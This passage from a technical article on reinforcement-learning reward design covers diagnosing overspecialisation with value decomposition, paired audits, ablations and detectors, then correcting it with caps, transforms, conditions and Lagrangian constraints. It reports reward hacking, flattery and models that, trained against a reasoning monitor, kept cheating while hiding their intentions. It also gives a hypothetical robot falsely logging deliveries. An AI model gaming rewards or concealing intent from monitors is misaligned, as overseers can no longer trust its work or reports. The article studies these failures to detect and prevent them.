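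A sweep on a small model can miss a failure that appears in a larger one. In one of Pan and colleagues' traffic simulations, the proxy reward was average speed. Agents with small networks let cars merge onto the motorway, while those with larger networks held them back so that the many cars already there could keep their speed. That reward used the wrong measure rather than the wrong weight, but a sweep on the small networks would still have missed the failure.

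If a sweep of reward weights stops too early, a weight that only delays overspecialisation can also appear to prevent it. It is safer to compare whole training curves than final scores, and to continue some runs beyond the planned length. A lower weight does not always slow the spread of a trait. When Wang, Hao and colleagues repeated their fixed-format run with bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, the format's share of high-scoring responses took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% in each run. They attribute this to the difficulty of the format, which the untrained model produced correctly only 66% of the time when asked for it directly.

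### Split the agent's value estimate by term

A sweep can reveal which weights cause trouble, but not which term is driving the agent's decisions at a given moment. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, developed a method at Sony AI that can. Many algorithms learn a value function Q(s, a), an estimate of the future reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Since the expected return is a weighted sum over the terms, so is its estimate:

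Q(s, a) = w1·Q1(s, a) + w2·Q2(s, a) + ... + wm·Qm(s, a)

Here m is the number of terms and Qi estimates the future return on term i alone.

To use the method, a designer gives the value network one output per term instead of a single output. After each step, the algorithm moves output i towards

ri + γ·Qi(s′, a′)

where ri is the reward just received on term i, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state and a′ is an action the policy would take there. The algorithm then adds up the weighted outputs and improves the policy against the sum, as it would normally do.

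MacGlashan and colleagues applied this to soft actor-critic, an algorithm that also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied, and treated that reward as one more term. Soft actor-critic trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating value. Taking the lower estimate separately for each term made the estimates too low, so the new version uses all the outputs of whichever network has the lower total. A further version adjusts the updates so that errors on one term do not overwhelm the rest. Across eight simulated tasks, it performed slightly better on average than the original algorithm.

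Their influence measure indicates how much each term affects the agent's choice of action. It compares the direction in which the agent would adjust its action with the direction it would take if term i were missing:

influence of term i = λ·‖∇Q − ∇Q₋i‖

In this formula, ∇Q is the slope of the total estimate as the action changes, ∇Q₋i is the slope without term i, and λ is the step size. Subtracting the slopes leaves only the contribution of term i, so the influence equals λ·|wi|·‖∇Qi‖. The influence is therefore proportional to the weight times the steepness of the term's estimate, much as the effective weight in GRPO is the weight times the spread. A term whose estimate is 100 points for every action has no influence, because its slope is zero.

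Suppose the parcel robot is choosing its speed in a corridor. Driving slightly faster raises the speed estimate by 3 points per unit of speed and lowers the care estimate by 1 point per unit. With weights of 1 for speed and 2 for care, the influences are in the ratio 3 to 2. Dividing each by their sum gives fractional influences of 60% for speed and 40% for care.

MacGlashan and colleagues used the measure to diagnose a failure in Bipedal Walker Hardcore, where a simulated two-legged robot has to cross obstacles. The robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs a penalty for falling. Early in training, the penalty had much more influence than the reward for progress, and the agent, which had learned to stand still, estimated its future progress at close to zero. A random policy falls far more often than it walks, so the agent learned about the penalty first and stopped exploring.

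The researchers tested the diagnosis by raising the weight on falling from near zero to 1 during training. In ten runs, the robots made significantly more progress over the first 200,000 updates than robots trained with a constant weight. However, the overspecialisation in not falling was temporary, since the algorithm eventually learned good policies even with a constant weight.

The method can also suggest problems nobody has confirmed. In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, the terms for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout training. Designers had added these terms only to guide learning, so the researchers suspected that the agent relied on them too much.

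The estimates can be wrong. For example, the agent sometimes predicted a positive return from the crash term in Lunar Lander, which can only subtract points. The estimates also describe only the current policy, so a designer can use them to recalculate that policy's value under new weights, but not to predict what the agent would do after retraining. Training also slows considerably in the version with adjusted updates, which completed 26 training steps per second on Bipedal Walker Hardcore, compared with 174 for the original. GRPO has no value function of this kind, so teams that use it have to rely on the logged spread of each reward term.

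### Audit for side traits

A paired audit tests whether any reward term favours a trait that nobody meant to reward. The team collects many responses to each prompt, sorts them by whether they have the trait, and compares the two groups' average scores under each term. OpenAI used this method to find the source of the goblins.

Suppose a customer-service chatbot is trained with one reward term for friendliness and another for accuracy, and the team wants to know whether either term encourages apologies. The table gives invented averages over ten responses to each of three prompts.

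| Prompt | Responses with an apology | Friendliness, with apology | Friendliness, without | Accuracy, with apology | Accuracy, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint about a late parcel | 8 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Question about opening hours | 5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Request for a birthday message | 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

On every prompt, responses with an apology score 0.10 higher for friendliness than those without. Pooling the responses from all prompts would give the opposite result, with an average of 0.53 for responses with an apology and 0.63 for the rest. This is because apologies are most common in replies to complaints, and these replies score low for friendliness with or without an apology.

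The average difference between responses with and without an apology is 0.10 for friendliness and −0.02 for accuracy. With a weight of 1 on accuracy and w on friendliness, an apology changes the total reward by about 0.10·w − 0.02 points. Training should make apologies rarer if w is below 0.2 and more common if it is above. If the algorithm normalises each term separately, the team should first divide each difference by that term's spread within the group. The team should also repeat the audit during training, because the differences change as the model changes.

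A real audit needs many more prompts. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts, their average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.02. That error is small enough to confirm the effect on friendliness but not the one on accuracy.

Responses that apologise may also be longer or warmer, so the comparison does not prove that the apology itself earns the extra points. To find out, the team can delete the apology from a response and score it again. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a general test that alters the formatting of some responses, damages the meaning of others, and compares how much the score changes. A score is easy to exploit if it changes a lot when the formatting is altered but little when the meaning is damaged.

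The team should also track the trait on prompts where the reward term does not apply, as OpenAI did with the goblins. Relative changes are more informative here than absolute ones. If apologies rise from 0.5% to 1.5% on rewarded prompts and from 0.1% to 0.3% on others, both rates have tripled, even though the second has risen by only 0.2 percentage points. Measuring such low rates takes a large sample, because a trait with a rate of 0.1% appears in only about ten of 10,000 responses.

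A paired audit can test only for traits on the team's list, and counting those traits can be difficult. For example, a search for a creature's name also finds answers to questions about that creature. In their study of format bias, Wang, Hao and colleagues excluded ordinary numbered and bulleted lists from their count because many tasks call for them.

### Remove changes one at a time and in combination

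When a release combines several changes, the team can use ablation (retraining the model without one or more of the changes) to find out which ones cause a problem. The next table gives invented rates of flattery for a release with three changes.

| Changes included | Flattering responses |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| New reward for user ratings | 4% |
| Smaller weight on accuracy | 2% |
| Newer training data | 3% |
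| Ratings and smaller weight | 15% |
| Ratings and newer data | 5% |
| Smaller weight and newer data | 3% |
| All three | 17% |

Each change looks almost harmless when the team adds it alone to the old model. But when the team removes one change at a time from the full release, flattery falls from 17% to 3% without the ratings and to 5% without the smaller weight. Without the newer data, it falls only to 15%.

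Those first two reductions are 14 and 12 percentage points, which add up to more than the whole 15-point rise. This suggests that the ratings and the smaller weight cause most of their harm in combination. Their combined effect is also larger than the sum of their separate effects on the log-odds, which predicts a rate of only 4%. The team could therefore keep either change if it reversed the other.

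Removing changes one at a time can fail when two of them are each sufficient to cause the problem. The problem remains whichever one the team removes, so neither appears to be the cause. Adding each change separately to the old model would show that either can cause the problem, which is a good reason to run both tests.

Testing every combination of changes soon becomes impractical, because ten changes have 1,024 combinations and each needs several seeds. Adding and removing each change separately, then testing pairs of those most suspected of causing overspecialisation, takes fewer runs. Ten changes form only 45 pairs.

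### Automatic detectors

Pan and colleagues proposed Polynomaly, an early standard test for automatic detection. The detector receives a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, and must classify other policies as acceptable or problematic without seeing their true reward. The researchers used small or medium-sized networks as the trusted policies because these had performed reasonably well without exploiting the proxy.

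Some simple detectors run an unknown policy and compare its action probabilities at regular intervals with those of a trusted policy in the same state. They measure the difference as a Hellinger distance, which is 0 if the probabilities match and 1 if the two policies never choose the same action. One detector scores a policy by the average distance and another by the range of distances over the episode.

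The table gives the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Simulation and fault in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Average distance | Range of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, area too small | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 57.1% |
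| Merging traffic, wrong measure | 23 (7) | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Averaging worked best on the two sets with wrong weights, but neither detector was reliable across all five. A third detector, which averaged another measure of distance, did slightly worse than guessing on the epidemic. The samples are also very small. Seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones give only 21 pairs to compare, so one pair changes the result by almost 5 percentage points.

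Pan and colleagues also report the F-1 score, which combines the share of flagged policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies that the detector flags. In the merging-traffic task with wrong reward weights, the best score was 0.824, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten policies.

Reweighting is meant to change behaviour, so a detector that measures distance from a trusted policy may flag both a successful correction and an overshoot if the old model is the trusted policy. A team can use such a detector to choose which policies to examine, but not to determine whether a change is harmful.

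Wang, Hao and colleagues tested a more recent detector on their six runs in which an irrelevant trait had spread. Their Reward Hacking Detection Agent is a language model with tools for reading and analysing training logs. It receives the prompts, rubrics, responses, training steps and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early responses with late ones, proposes which shortcut the trained model has learned, counts how often the shortcut appears and narrows down the step at which it became established.

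The best version found the onset in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Most of the error came from the fixed-format run, where the trait spread too gradually to have a sharp starting point. General-purpose coding agents given the same logs also detected all six, with average errors of 33 to 70 steps. Two simpler monitors, which examined three responses at each of 16 steps without comparing steps, missed three of the runs. Seeing the total score did not help them detect more.

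These results are promising for drift that is hard to see in a single response, but every run in the test contained a problem. The researchers left out the two runs in which the trait had not spread, so the test does not show how often the detector raises false alarms. Each run also had only one injected trait, whereas a commercial model may acquire several at once.

If developers add a detector's output to the reward, the detector becomes another proxy. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe coding experiments in which models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning kept cheating but learned to hide their intentions.

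### What human testers notice

Someone has to decide what an automatic measure counts. A person reading a response takes in its tone, content, length and wording together, and can find it strange before knowing why. Human testers are therefore especially useful for traits that have no metric. The goblin investigation began with such impressions.

Testers' impressions of a model are easy to dismiss, as OpenAI's testers found with the April version of GPT-4o. In the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert estimates that the company had hundreds of signals to check before that release. He adds that identifying what is wrong with a strange model can be very hard, and that relying on testers' impressions feels risky.

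A team can make these impressions more useful by asking testers to compare the old and new models without knowing which is which. Testers should report anything unusual separately from which response they prefer, because they may recognise flattery and still enjoy it. If several testers mention the same oddity, the team can define it as a trait and run a paired audit.

People can apply such definitions fairly consistently. Five researchers on Wang, Hao and colleagues' team each rated whether 120 responses showed a given trait not at all, weakly or strongly, without knowing when in training the model had written them. All five agreed on 85 responses, and almost all disagreements were between neighbouring ratings. The raters had studied the definitions and practised on examples, so ordinary testers might agree less often.

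Human testing is least reliable for rare traits. If a trait appears in 1% of responses, a tester who reads 50 has about a 60% chance of never seeing it. Testers notice some traits, like the goblins, only after seeing them repeatedly. They need to read many responses from the same model, preferably over several days of ordinary use.

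## Correcting the reward: limits, conditions and constraints

Once a team has traced overspecialisation to one reward term, the obvious repair is to lower that term's weight and retrain. This is enough for the parcel robot, which does what its designers want at a speed weight of 2 but not at 3. In other cases no fixed weight produces the behaviour the designers want, and they have to change how the reward uses the term.

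### When no fixed weight is right

Retuning the weights cannot produce the desired compromise if it lies below the straight line between two other policies on the trade-off curve, as the (4, 4) policy did with (10, 0) and (0, 10).

The right weight can also change during training. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, studied exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states. A bonus helps the agent find the task's own rewards but may distract it afterwards. In their toy example, the agent earns a point for every step it spends at a goal at the top of a map. Objects in a corridor at the bottom appear in new places in every episode, so the corridor always counts as unfamiliar. An agent trained with a constant bonus weight earned less task reward than one trained with no bonus.

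Tuning a reward weight also fits it to a particular length of training. Moskovitz and colleagues chose fixed weights for two reward terms using runs of 128,000 steps. When they trained for three times as long, the fixed weights gave less stable results than weights that kept adjusting during training.

### Caps and diminishing returns

A cap stops a term from paying beyond a target c:

capped reward = min(r, c)

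Suppose the robot's designers cap the speed term at 90 deliveries a day. At a speed weight of 3, the totals for the cautious, steady, brisk and rushed policies become 120, 230, 245 and 220, so the brisk policy wins. The cap also makes the exact weight matter much less. The brisk policy is now best at every speed weight above 1.5, rather than only between 1.5 and 2.5, because the rushed policy's ten extra deliveries add nothing to its total while its 25 extra knocks still reduce it.

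A daily cap also removes any credit for making up a shortfall on another day. With a cap of 90 deliveries, a robot that makes 70 on a crowded day and 110 on a quiet one averages 90 a day but is credited with only 80.

A cap removes the reward for going further but does not penalise it, so the agent may still overshoot if another term favours the same behaviour. If the designers set both weights at 1, keep the cap and add the earlier bonus for parcels that arrive on time, the brisk policy scores 125 and the rushed one 130, so the robot rushes again. The capped term also keeps its full weight below the cap, where it can still outweigh the others. In language models, a cap limits a term's reward but not its effective weight, as Kim and Kumar showed with a capped bonus for harmful reasoning.

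*Designing Non-greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents with Diminishing Reward Shaping* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a gentler method, which multiplies each reward by a factor that depends on I, the total reward over the last few steps. The factor can be a step, equal to 1 up to a limit τ and 0 above it, or a gradual decay, e^(−I/τ). With the decay and τ = 2, an apple worth 1 point is worth 0.61 after one recent apple, 0.37 after two and 0.14 after four. The agent has to observe I, since otherwise the same action in the same situation would bring different rewards for no visible reason.

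The limit on recent reward was meant to stop faster agents from taking nearly everything in games where agents compete for apples or prey. With the limit, slower agents collected more, and a step function worked over a wider range of limits than a decay did. When apples grew back slowly, the method made little difference because the faster agent was rarely close to its limit. A limit on recent reward restricts only the rate of earning, since the agent can wait until earlier rewards no longer count and then resume.

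### Concave transforms and soft minimums

Diminishing returns can make a balanced policy win where a weighted sum would pick an extreme. The designers replace each score with a concave function of it, in which every extra point adds less than the one before:

total = w1·f(r1) + w2·f(r2)

The table compares a plain sum with two alternatives, using weights of 1.

| Policy | Sum | Sum of square roots | Soft minimum with τ = 1 |
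|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | **10** | 3.16 | 0.00 |
| (0, 10) | **10** | 3.16 | 0.00 |
| (4, 4) | 8 | **4.00** | **3.31** |

With square roots and two weights that add up to 1, the compromise scores highest when the first weight is between about 0.37 and 0.63, whereas with the plain sum it never does.

As with the earlier rule that judged a result by its worse score, it matters whether designers transform the scores before or after averaging them over episodes. A coin toss between the two extremes earns 3.16 if they transform first and 4.47 if they average first, so designers who need balance in every episode should transform first.

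Transforming the reward at every step can make the agent balance the terms within each step when balancing them across steps would be better. In the earlier example, where the agent chooses between (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at every step, alternating between the first two options was better on both terms than always taking the third. But the square roots add up to 1.73 for either of the first two options and 2 for the third, so the agent always takes the third. Smith and colleagues list the choice between transforming rewards and transforming value estimates as an open question. A commenter on their essay adds that transforming each reward makes the agent more risk-averse but slows learning.

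Another approach is to reward only the lowest score. The agent then gains nothing from improving any other term, which leaves it with little to learn from. A soft minimum keeps a small incentive for the other terms:

soft minimum = −τ·log(e^(−r1/τ) + e^(−r2/τ))

This is close to the true minimum when τ is small and ranks policies almost as a plain sum would when τ is large. In the example, the compromise ranks first as long as τ is below about 12.

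Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert developed a related method called soft maximin, which gives diminishing credit for gains and exponentially growing penalties for losses. They compared it with an agent that first brings safety up to a threshold and only then pursues performance. Their agent pursued safety and performance at the same time, and it solved BreakableBottles, a toy problem about avoiding side effects, faster than the other agent. One toy problem is limited evidence, and they were still testing how well the two approaches work when the task and its rewards change.

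All these transforms depend on the scale and zero point of each score. Adding 10 to every score on the first term doesn't change the ranking under a weighted sum, but the square roots now add up to 4.47 for (20, 0), 6.32 for (10, 10) and 5.74 for (14, 4), so the policy that originally scored (0, 10) wins. Smith and colleagues call the choice of comparable scales the objective calibration problem and describe it as unsolved.

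Heavy penalties for losses can also stop an agent from acting. For example, an action might gain 2 points on each of four objectives but lose 2 on a fifth, for a plain sum of +6. If each score is first transformed by f(x) = 1 − e^(−x), the gains are worth a total of 3.46 and the loss −6.39, so doing nothing, which scores 0, scores higher. Smith and colleagues call this decision paralysis and suggest that the agent could ask for human feedback when it occurs.

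### Rewards that depend on a condition

Designers can also make a less important term pay only when a more important one is satisfied. Liu and colleagues write the rule as follows, where t is a threshold on the more important term:

conditioned reward = r_k if r_l ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

They applied it to mathematics problems, so that an answer of at most 4,000 tokens earned the length reward only if it was correct.

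| Answer | Plain reward | Conditioned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 2 | 2 |
| Long and correct | 1 | 1 |
| Short and wrong | 1 | 0 |
| Long and wrong | 0 | 0 |

A short wrong answer receives as much as a long correct one under the plain reward, but nothing under the conditioned reward. The shortest answer therefore no longer gets a higher length reward when every answer to a hard problem is wrong, but when every answer is correct, differences in length still determine the whole update.

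The next table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B. Each entry lists accuracy, then the share of responses over the length limit.

| Test | Before training | GRPO, plain | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, plain | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 53.1% / 0.2% | **57.7%** / 12.3% |
| AMC | 82.9% / 57.2% | 83.8% / 0.6% | 82.9% / 8.6% | 84.0% / 0.3% | **85.9%** / 3.8% |
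| Olympiad | 58.2% / 60.6% | 60.2% / 1.1% | 59.1% / 10.3% | 59.7% / 0.4% | **60.8%** / 6.2% |
| MATH | 93.6% / 26.0% | **94.1%** / 0.5% | 93.2% / 2.7% | 93.9% / 0.1% | 93.9% / 1.4% |
| Minerva | 49.8% / 41.8% | 53.2% / 0.2% | 53.2% / 2.5% | **53.8%** / 0.1% | 53.4% / 1.0% |

On AIME, the condition raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points under GDPO and 3.1 under GRPO. Only the GDPO model trained with the condition did better than the untrained model. Across the five tests, the condition raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points under GDPO and hardly at all under GRPO, although GRPO's responses exceeded the limit much more often.

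The gain also came with longer answers. Twelve per cent of the model's AIME responses ran over the limit, compared with 0.2% under the plain reward, so some of the improvement may come from having more room to reason. The AIME gain under GDPO is about 22 of the 480 responses, and part of it may be due to chance. The training curves support Liu and colleagues' explanation more directly. With the condition, the model no longer shortened its answers quickly at the start of training, and correctness fell only slightly before recovering.

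Putting a condition on a reward term works badly when the model rarely meets the condition, because the term then contributes nothing in most groups, as with any rarely earned reward. Combining conditions makes this worse. If a model meets each of four independent conditions in 80% of its responses, it meets all four in only 41%.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) tests a reward with strict conditions in simulated driving. The reward is the benchmark's overall score, which falls to zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives the wrong way or runs a red light. After GRPO training with this reward, a 3-billion-parameter model already trained on human driving scored 0.612 in real test scenes, down from 0.651. The paper attributes the drop to the sparse reward signal. But before GRPO the model already stayed in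 the drivable area in 79% of scenes and usually met the other conditions, so reward was hardly rare. The drop might also reflect poor transfer to the difficult test scenes.

A condition on a reward is also only as reliable as the check that decides whether it has been met. If an automatic marker accepts some wrong answers, the model earns both the correctness and brevity rewards for them.

### Constraints and feedback

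Instead of choosing weights, designers can state how much of each thing they require and let training find the weights. The problem is then to maximise the return on a main term, J0, while keeping the return on every other term, Ji, at or above a threshold θi. The usual method combines these into one expression, the Lagrangian:

L = J0 + μ1·(J1 − θ1) + ... + μn·(Jn − θn)

Each μi is a Lagrange multiplier, which can't be negative. While the multipliers stay fixed, the thresholds only add a constant, so the best policy is the one that maximises an ordinary weighted sum with μi as the weight on term i. Training repeats four steps:

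1. Run the current policy and measure its average return on each constrained term.
2. Subtract that return from the threshold to find the shortfall.
3. Change the multiplier to max(0, μi + η·(θi − Ji)), where η is a step size.
4. Improve the policy on the weighted sum with the new multipliers.

Each term with a threshold has a multiplier that serves as its weight. The multiplier rises while the term is below its threshold and falls while the term is above it, stopping at zero.

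Suppose the robot must take as much care as possible while making at least 90 deliveries a day. The weight on care is 1, the multiplier on speed starts at 1 and the step size is 0.04.

| Round | Speed multiplier | Best policy | Deliveries | Shortfall | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | Steady | 80 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.4 | Steady | 80 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | Brisk | 90 | 0 | 1.8 |

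The multiplier stops at 1.8 with the brisk policy in place, although nobody chose that weight. A fixed penalty uses the same expression but keeps the multiplier constant instead of adjusting it through feedback. *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives its penalty for long reasoning this way.

The feedback doesn't always settle. If the designers ask for 85 deliveries, which no single policy gives exactly, the multiplier rises to 1.4 and then to 1.6. At 1.6, the robot switches to the brisk policy and exceeds the target by five. The multiplier then falls back to 1.4, the robot returns to the steady policy, and the cycle repeats. Deliveries average 85, but the robot's final behaviour depends on when training stops.

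Moskovitz and colleagues note that proofs for this method often guarantee only that the averages of the policies and multipliers converge. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that nobody can usefully average the parameters of a large model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes a modified update under which the final policy also converges.

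Constraints also don't remove the problem of dents in the Pareto front, because the standard way to enforce them, the Lagrangian, still maximises a weighted sum. Suppose the designers want the highest possible first score with a second score of at least 4, and the options are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The right choice is (4, 4). In the Lagrangian with multiplier μ, however, (4, 4) scores 4, while the two extremes score 10 − 4μ and 6μ, and the better of them always scores at least 6. Training therefore swings between the extremes.

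A KL penalty makes the swings smaller, because the policy then changes gradually with the multiplier. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) shows that a constrained term responds to its own multiplier at the same rate as to an ordinary weight. In its experiment, a policy chose between two answers to each prompt to maximise safety while keeping helpfulness above a threshold. The initial policy missed the threshold by 0.2394. After training, the shortfall was 0.0006 on the training data and zero on the test data, and safety improved. These scores come from learned reward models, so the result shows that the method meets its thresholds but not that people would find the answers safer.

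### Constraints on composite reward models

A composite reward model combines several reward models, each measuring one aspect of quality. Moskovitz and colleagues, in work first released in October 2023, used constraints to keep each model's reward within the range where it is still useful.

In one experiment, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, was trained to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward term measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. Each term's proxy point was the value at which a separate evaluation score peaked when the model was trained on that term alone. A surface fitted to the evaluation scores over both terms together peaked at different values, because the two terms are correlated. Thresholds based on this joint peak worked better than thresholds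 based on each term alone.

In their most successful method, the main goal is to stay close to the original model, and each reward term has to equal its proxy point. The multipliers can become negative in this version, so once a term passes its target, raising it further reduces the model's reward. Another version set only lower limits, so the intent score rose past its proxy point, and the results were slightly worse. Both versions beat training with fixed weights, even though the researchers had used ten runs to tune those weights, as many as they used to find the proxy points. A version that maximised both terms under upper limits did less well, which they attribute to unstable training.

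The thresholds had to be accurate. With thresholds 10% too low, the evaluation score rose quickly but levelled off early, and with thresholds 10% too high, the model over-optimised the rewards and did worse. To avoid the preliminary runs, the researchers also tried a search that adjusts the thresholds during a single run of 256,000 steps. It performed well, although it sometimes settled on a local optimum.

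The experiments used one small model, two reward terms and automatic measures of text quality instead of human judgment. The multipliers were also unstable enough to need bounds. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeated the method with a single learned reward and found that the smooth function used as a bound kept multipliers high for too long after the policy had met its target. The paper replaced that function with a cut-off at −1 and 1.

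### Safety limits for language models

Safe RLHF, another method from 2023, trains a reward model on judgments of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgments of harm. It then trains the policy to maximise the helpfulness reward, minus a KL penalty, while keeping the average cost at or below a limit (*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, 2026). *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) describes this procedure as more complex and less stable than ordinary training on human feedback, because the policy and the multiplier that weights the cost change at the same time.

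A limit on average cost can hide rare but serious harm. If 99 responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 99, the average is zero. Later methods therefore use stricter requirements. HC-RLHF demands high confidence that the model is safe, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* instead drops the adjustable multiplier and uses a fixed penalty:

penalty = λ·max(average cost − limit, 0)

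The penalty applies only while the average cost exceeds the limit, so it doesn't make a model more cautious once the model is safe enough. But the designers have to make λ large enough for the penalty to outweigh any reward the model gains by exceeding the limit.

### Multipliers in GRPO

GRPO's shared denominator distorts fixed weights, and it can also prevent a multiplier from having its intended effect. Girgis and colleagues therefore standardise the terms before summing them, as GDPO does. They also define each constraint as a yes-or-no check, so its threshold is a rate, such as a collision in at most 1% of scenes.

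The table shows their driving results in real test scenes. All values run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Training | Stays in drivable area | Avoids collisions | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.789 | 0.953 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Equal weights, summed first | 0.625 | 0.891 | 0.968 | 0.445 |
| Equal weights, standardised first | 0.661 | 0.908 | 0.954 | 0.490 |
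| Constraints, summed first | 0.887 | 0.955 | 0.868 | 0.743 |
| Constraints, standardised first | 0.928 | 0.957 | 0.796 | **0.774** |
| Constraints with PPO | 0.891 | 0.986 | 0.721 | 0.737 |

With equal weights, the car overspecialised in making progress and left the drivable area more often than before training. With constraints, it drove more safely, but it travelled a little less far when the researchers standardised the reward terms before summing them. When they summed the terms first, the multiplier for staying in the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, yet the car still missed the target. Progress kept increasing for much of training even though its weight had fallen close to zero.

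None of the constrained methods reached the required 99% rate for both collisions and the drivable area in these scenes. In a second set of artificial scenes, the PPO version, which learns a separate value function, had the best overall score, 0.536, compared with 0.516 for the best GRPO version. These results are therefore stronger evidence for constraints over equal weights than for one algorithm over another. Training with weights that the researchers adjusted by hand, after seeing where the original model failed, gave a score of 0.623 in the real scenes.

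Girgis and colleagues also trained models on school mathematics, with brevity as the main goal and constraints on correctness and format. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained with GDPO averaged 127 tokens per answer and got 76.8% right, while the constrained model averaged 257 tokens and got 88.7% right. The constraint stopped the model from trading correctness for brevity, the same fault that Liu and colleagues addressed with a condition.

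### An exploration bonus that adjusts itself

Designers often don't know what threshold to set because they don't know how well an agent could do. Chen and colleagues' Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO) avoids this problem by training a second policy for comparison. The first policy learns from the task reward and the exploration bonus together, and the second learns from the task reward alone. The first policy must do as well on the task as the best policy trained without the bonus.

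The mixed policy maximises

(1 + α)·task reward + exploration bonus

where α is the multiplier. After each round of training, α changes to

α − step size·(task return of the mixed policy − task return of the task-only policy)

When the mixed policy's task return is lower than the other policy's, α rises and the bonus has less influence, and when that return is higher, α falls and the agent explores more. For instance, with a step size of 0.01 and task returns of 40 for the mixed policy and 60 for the other, α rises by 0.2. In practice, the algorithm estimates the difference in returns from one policy's experience, which assumes that the two policies remain similar.

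The researchers tested EIPO on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. They estimated the probability that a run with one method would beat a run with another on a randomly chosen game. An agent with a fixed bonus weight beat the agent trained on the game score alone with a probability of 0.49, so the bonus helped in some games and hurt as much in others. For EIPO the probability was 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.67.

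EIPO had a 0.59 probability of beating a bonus that shrank on a fixed schedule. In most games α rose during training, consistent with such a schedule. But in Carnival α fell late in training and the score jumped, which suggests the agent still needed to explore. In games where the fixed bonus was already useful, EIPO's average score was higher, but the confidence intervals were too wide to show a real difference.

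EIPO still has its own settings, including the starting value of α and the step size. The researchers used the same values in every game, but the gains were less consistent with another kind of bonus. The method also suits Atari especially well because the game score is exactly what the designers want to maximise. When the main reward is a proxy, matching the best policy on that reward does not protect against over-optimising it.

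### Objections to constraints

Designers have to choose thresholds just as they choose weights, and a badly chosen threshold can cause overspecialisation. If the parcel robot's designers require 110 deliveries a day, no policy can meet the target, so the shortfall never disappears. The multiplier therefore keeps growing, and the robot settles on the rushed policy, with 50 knocks a day. An upper bound on the multiplier limits this effect, but a bound that is too low can leave an attainable target unmet.

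Thresholds do have a practical advantage, because designers can more easily say that at most 1% of trips may end in a collision than decide how many metres of progress a collision is worth. A threshold also keeps its meaning if they change the algorithm or the other terms, whereas a weight may not. This advantage mostly disappears for learned scores without natural units, such as a reward model's rating of warmth. In the earlier chatbot example, requiring an average warmth of at least 1.11 would drive the weight to 2 and lower the average true value from 1.36 to 1.17.

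A better formula also doesn't guarantee successful training, and the choice of model can matter at least as much. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) compared nine established ways of combining rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity on mathematics problems, including a weighted sum, Lagrange multipliers and a smooth relative of the soft minimum. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, eight methods improved brevity and clarity at the expense of accuracy, and the model failed to learn with the ninth. On the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, only the weighted sum made that trade-off, and seven methods improved all three qualities.

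An agent can satisfy a constraint on a flawed proxy without doing what its designers want. A robot that must make 90 deliveries could log parcels that are still on board, and a growing multiplier would strengthen its incentive to do so. An upper limit at the proxy point prevents the agent from pushing the score further, but the same score can come from good or bad behaviour. The joint peak found by Moskovitz and colleagues shows that the safe level of one reward also depends on the other, so designers would have to measure the proxy points again after any large change to the rewards. Every method that Moskovitz and colleagues tested also needs some access to the true objective or a trusted substitute for it.

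## Adjusting weights during training and repairing a trained model

Lagrange multipliers adjust a term's weight by comparing its return with a threshold that the designers choose. Several methods from 2026 need no threshold and set the weights from the scores in each training batch. These methods shift effort towards terms the model has not yet learned, which can otherwise lose influence because of sparsity and saturation.

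### Weighting terms by their relative spread

He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, use the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of a term's scores divided by their average. Each term's weight is its share of the total:

CV_k = σ_k / μ_k

w_k = CV_k / (CV_1 + ... + CV_n)

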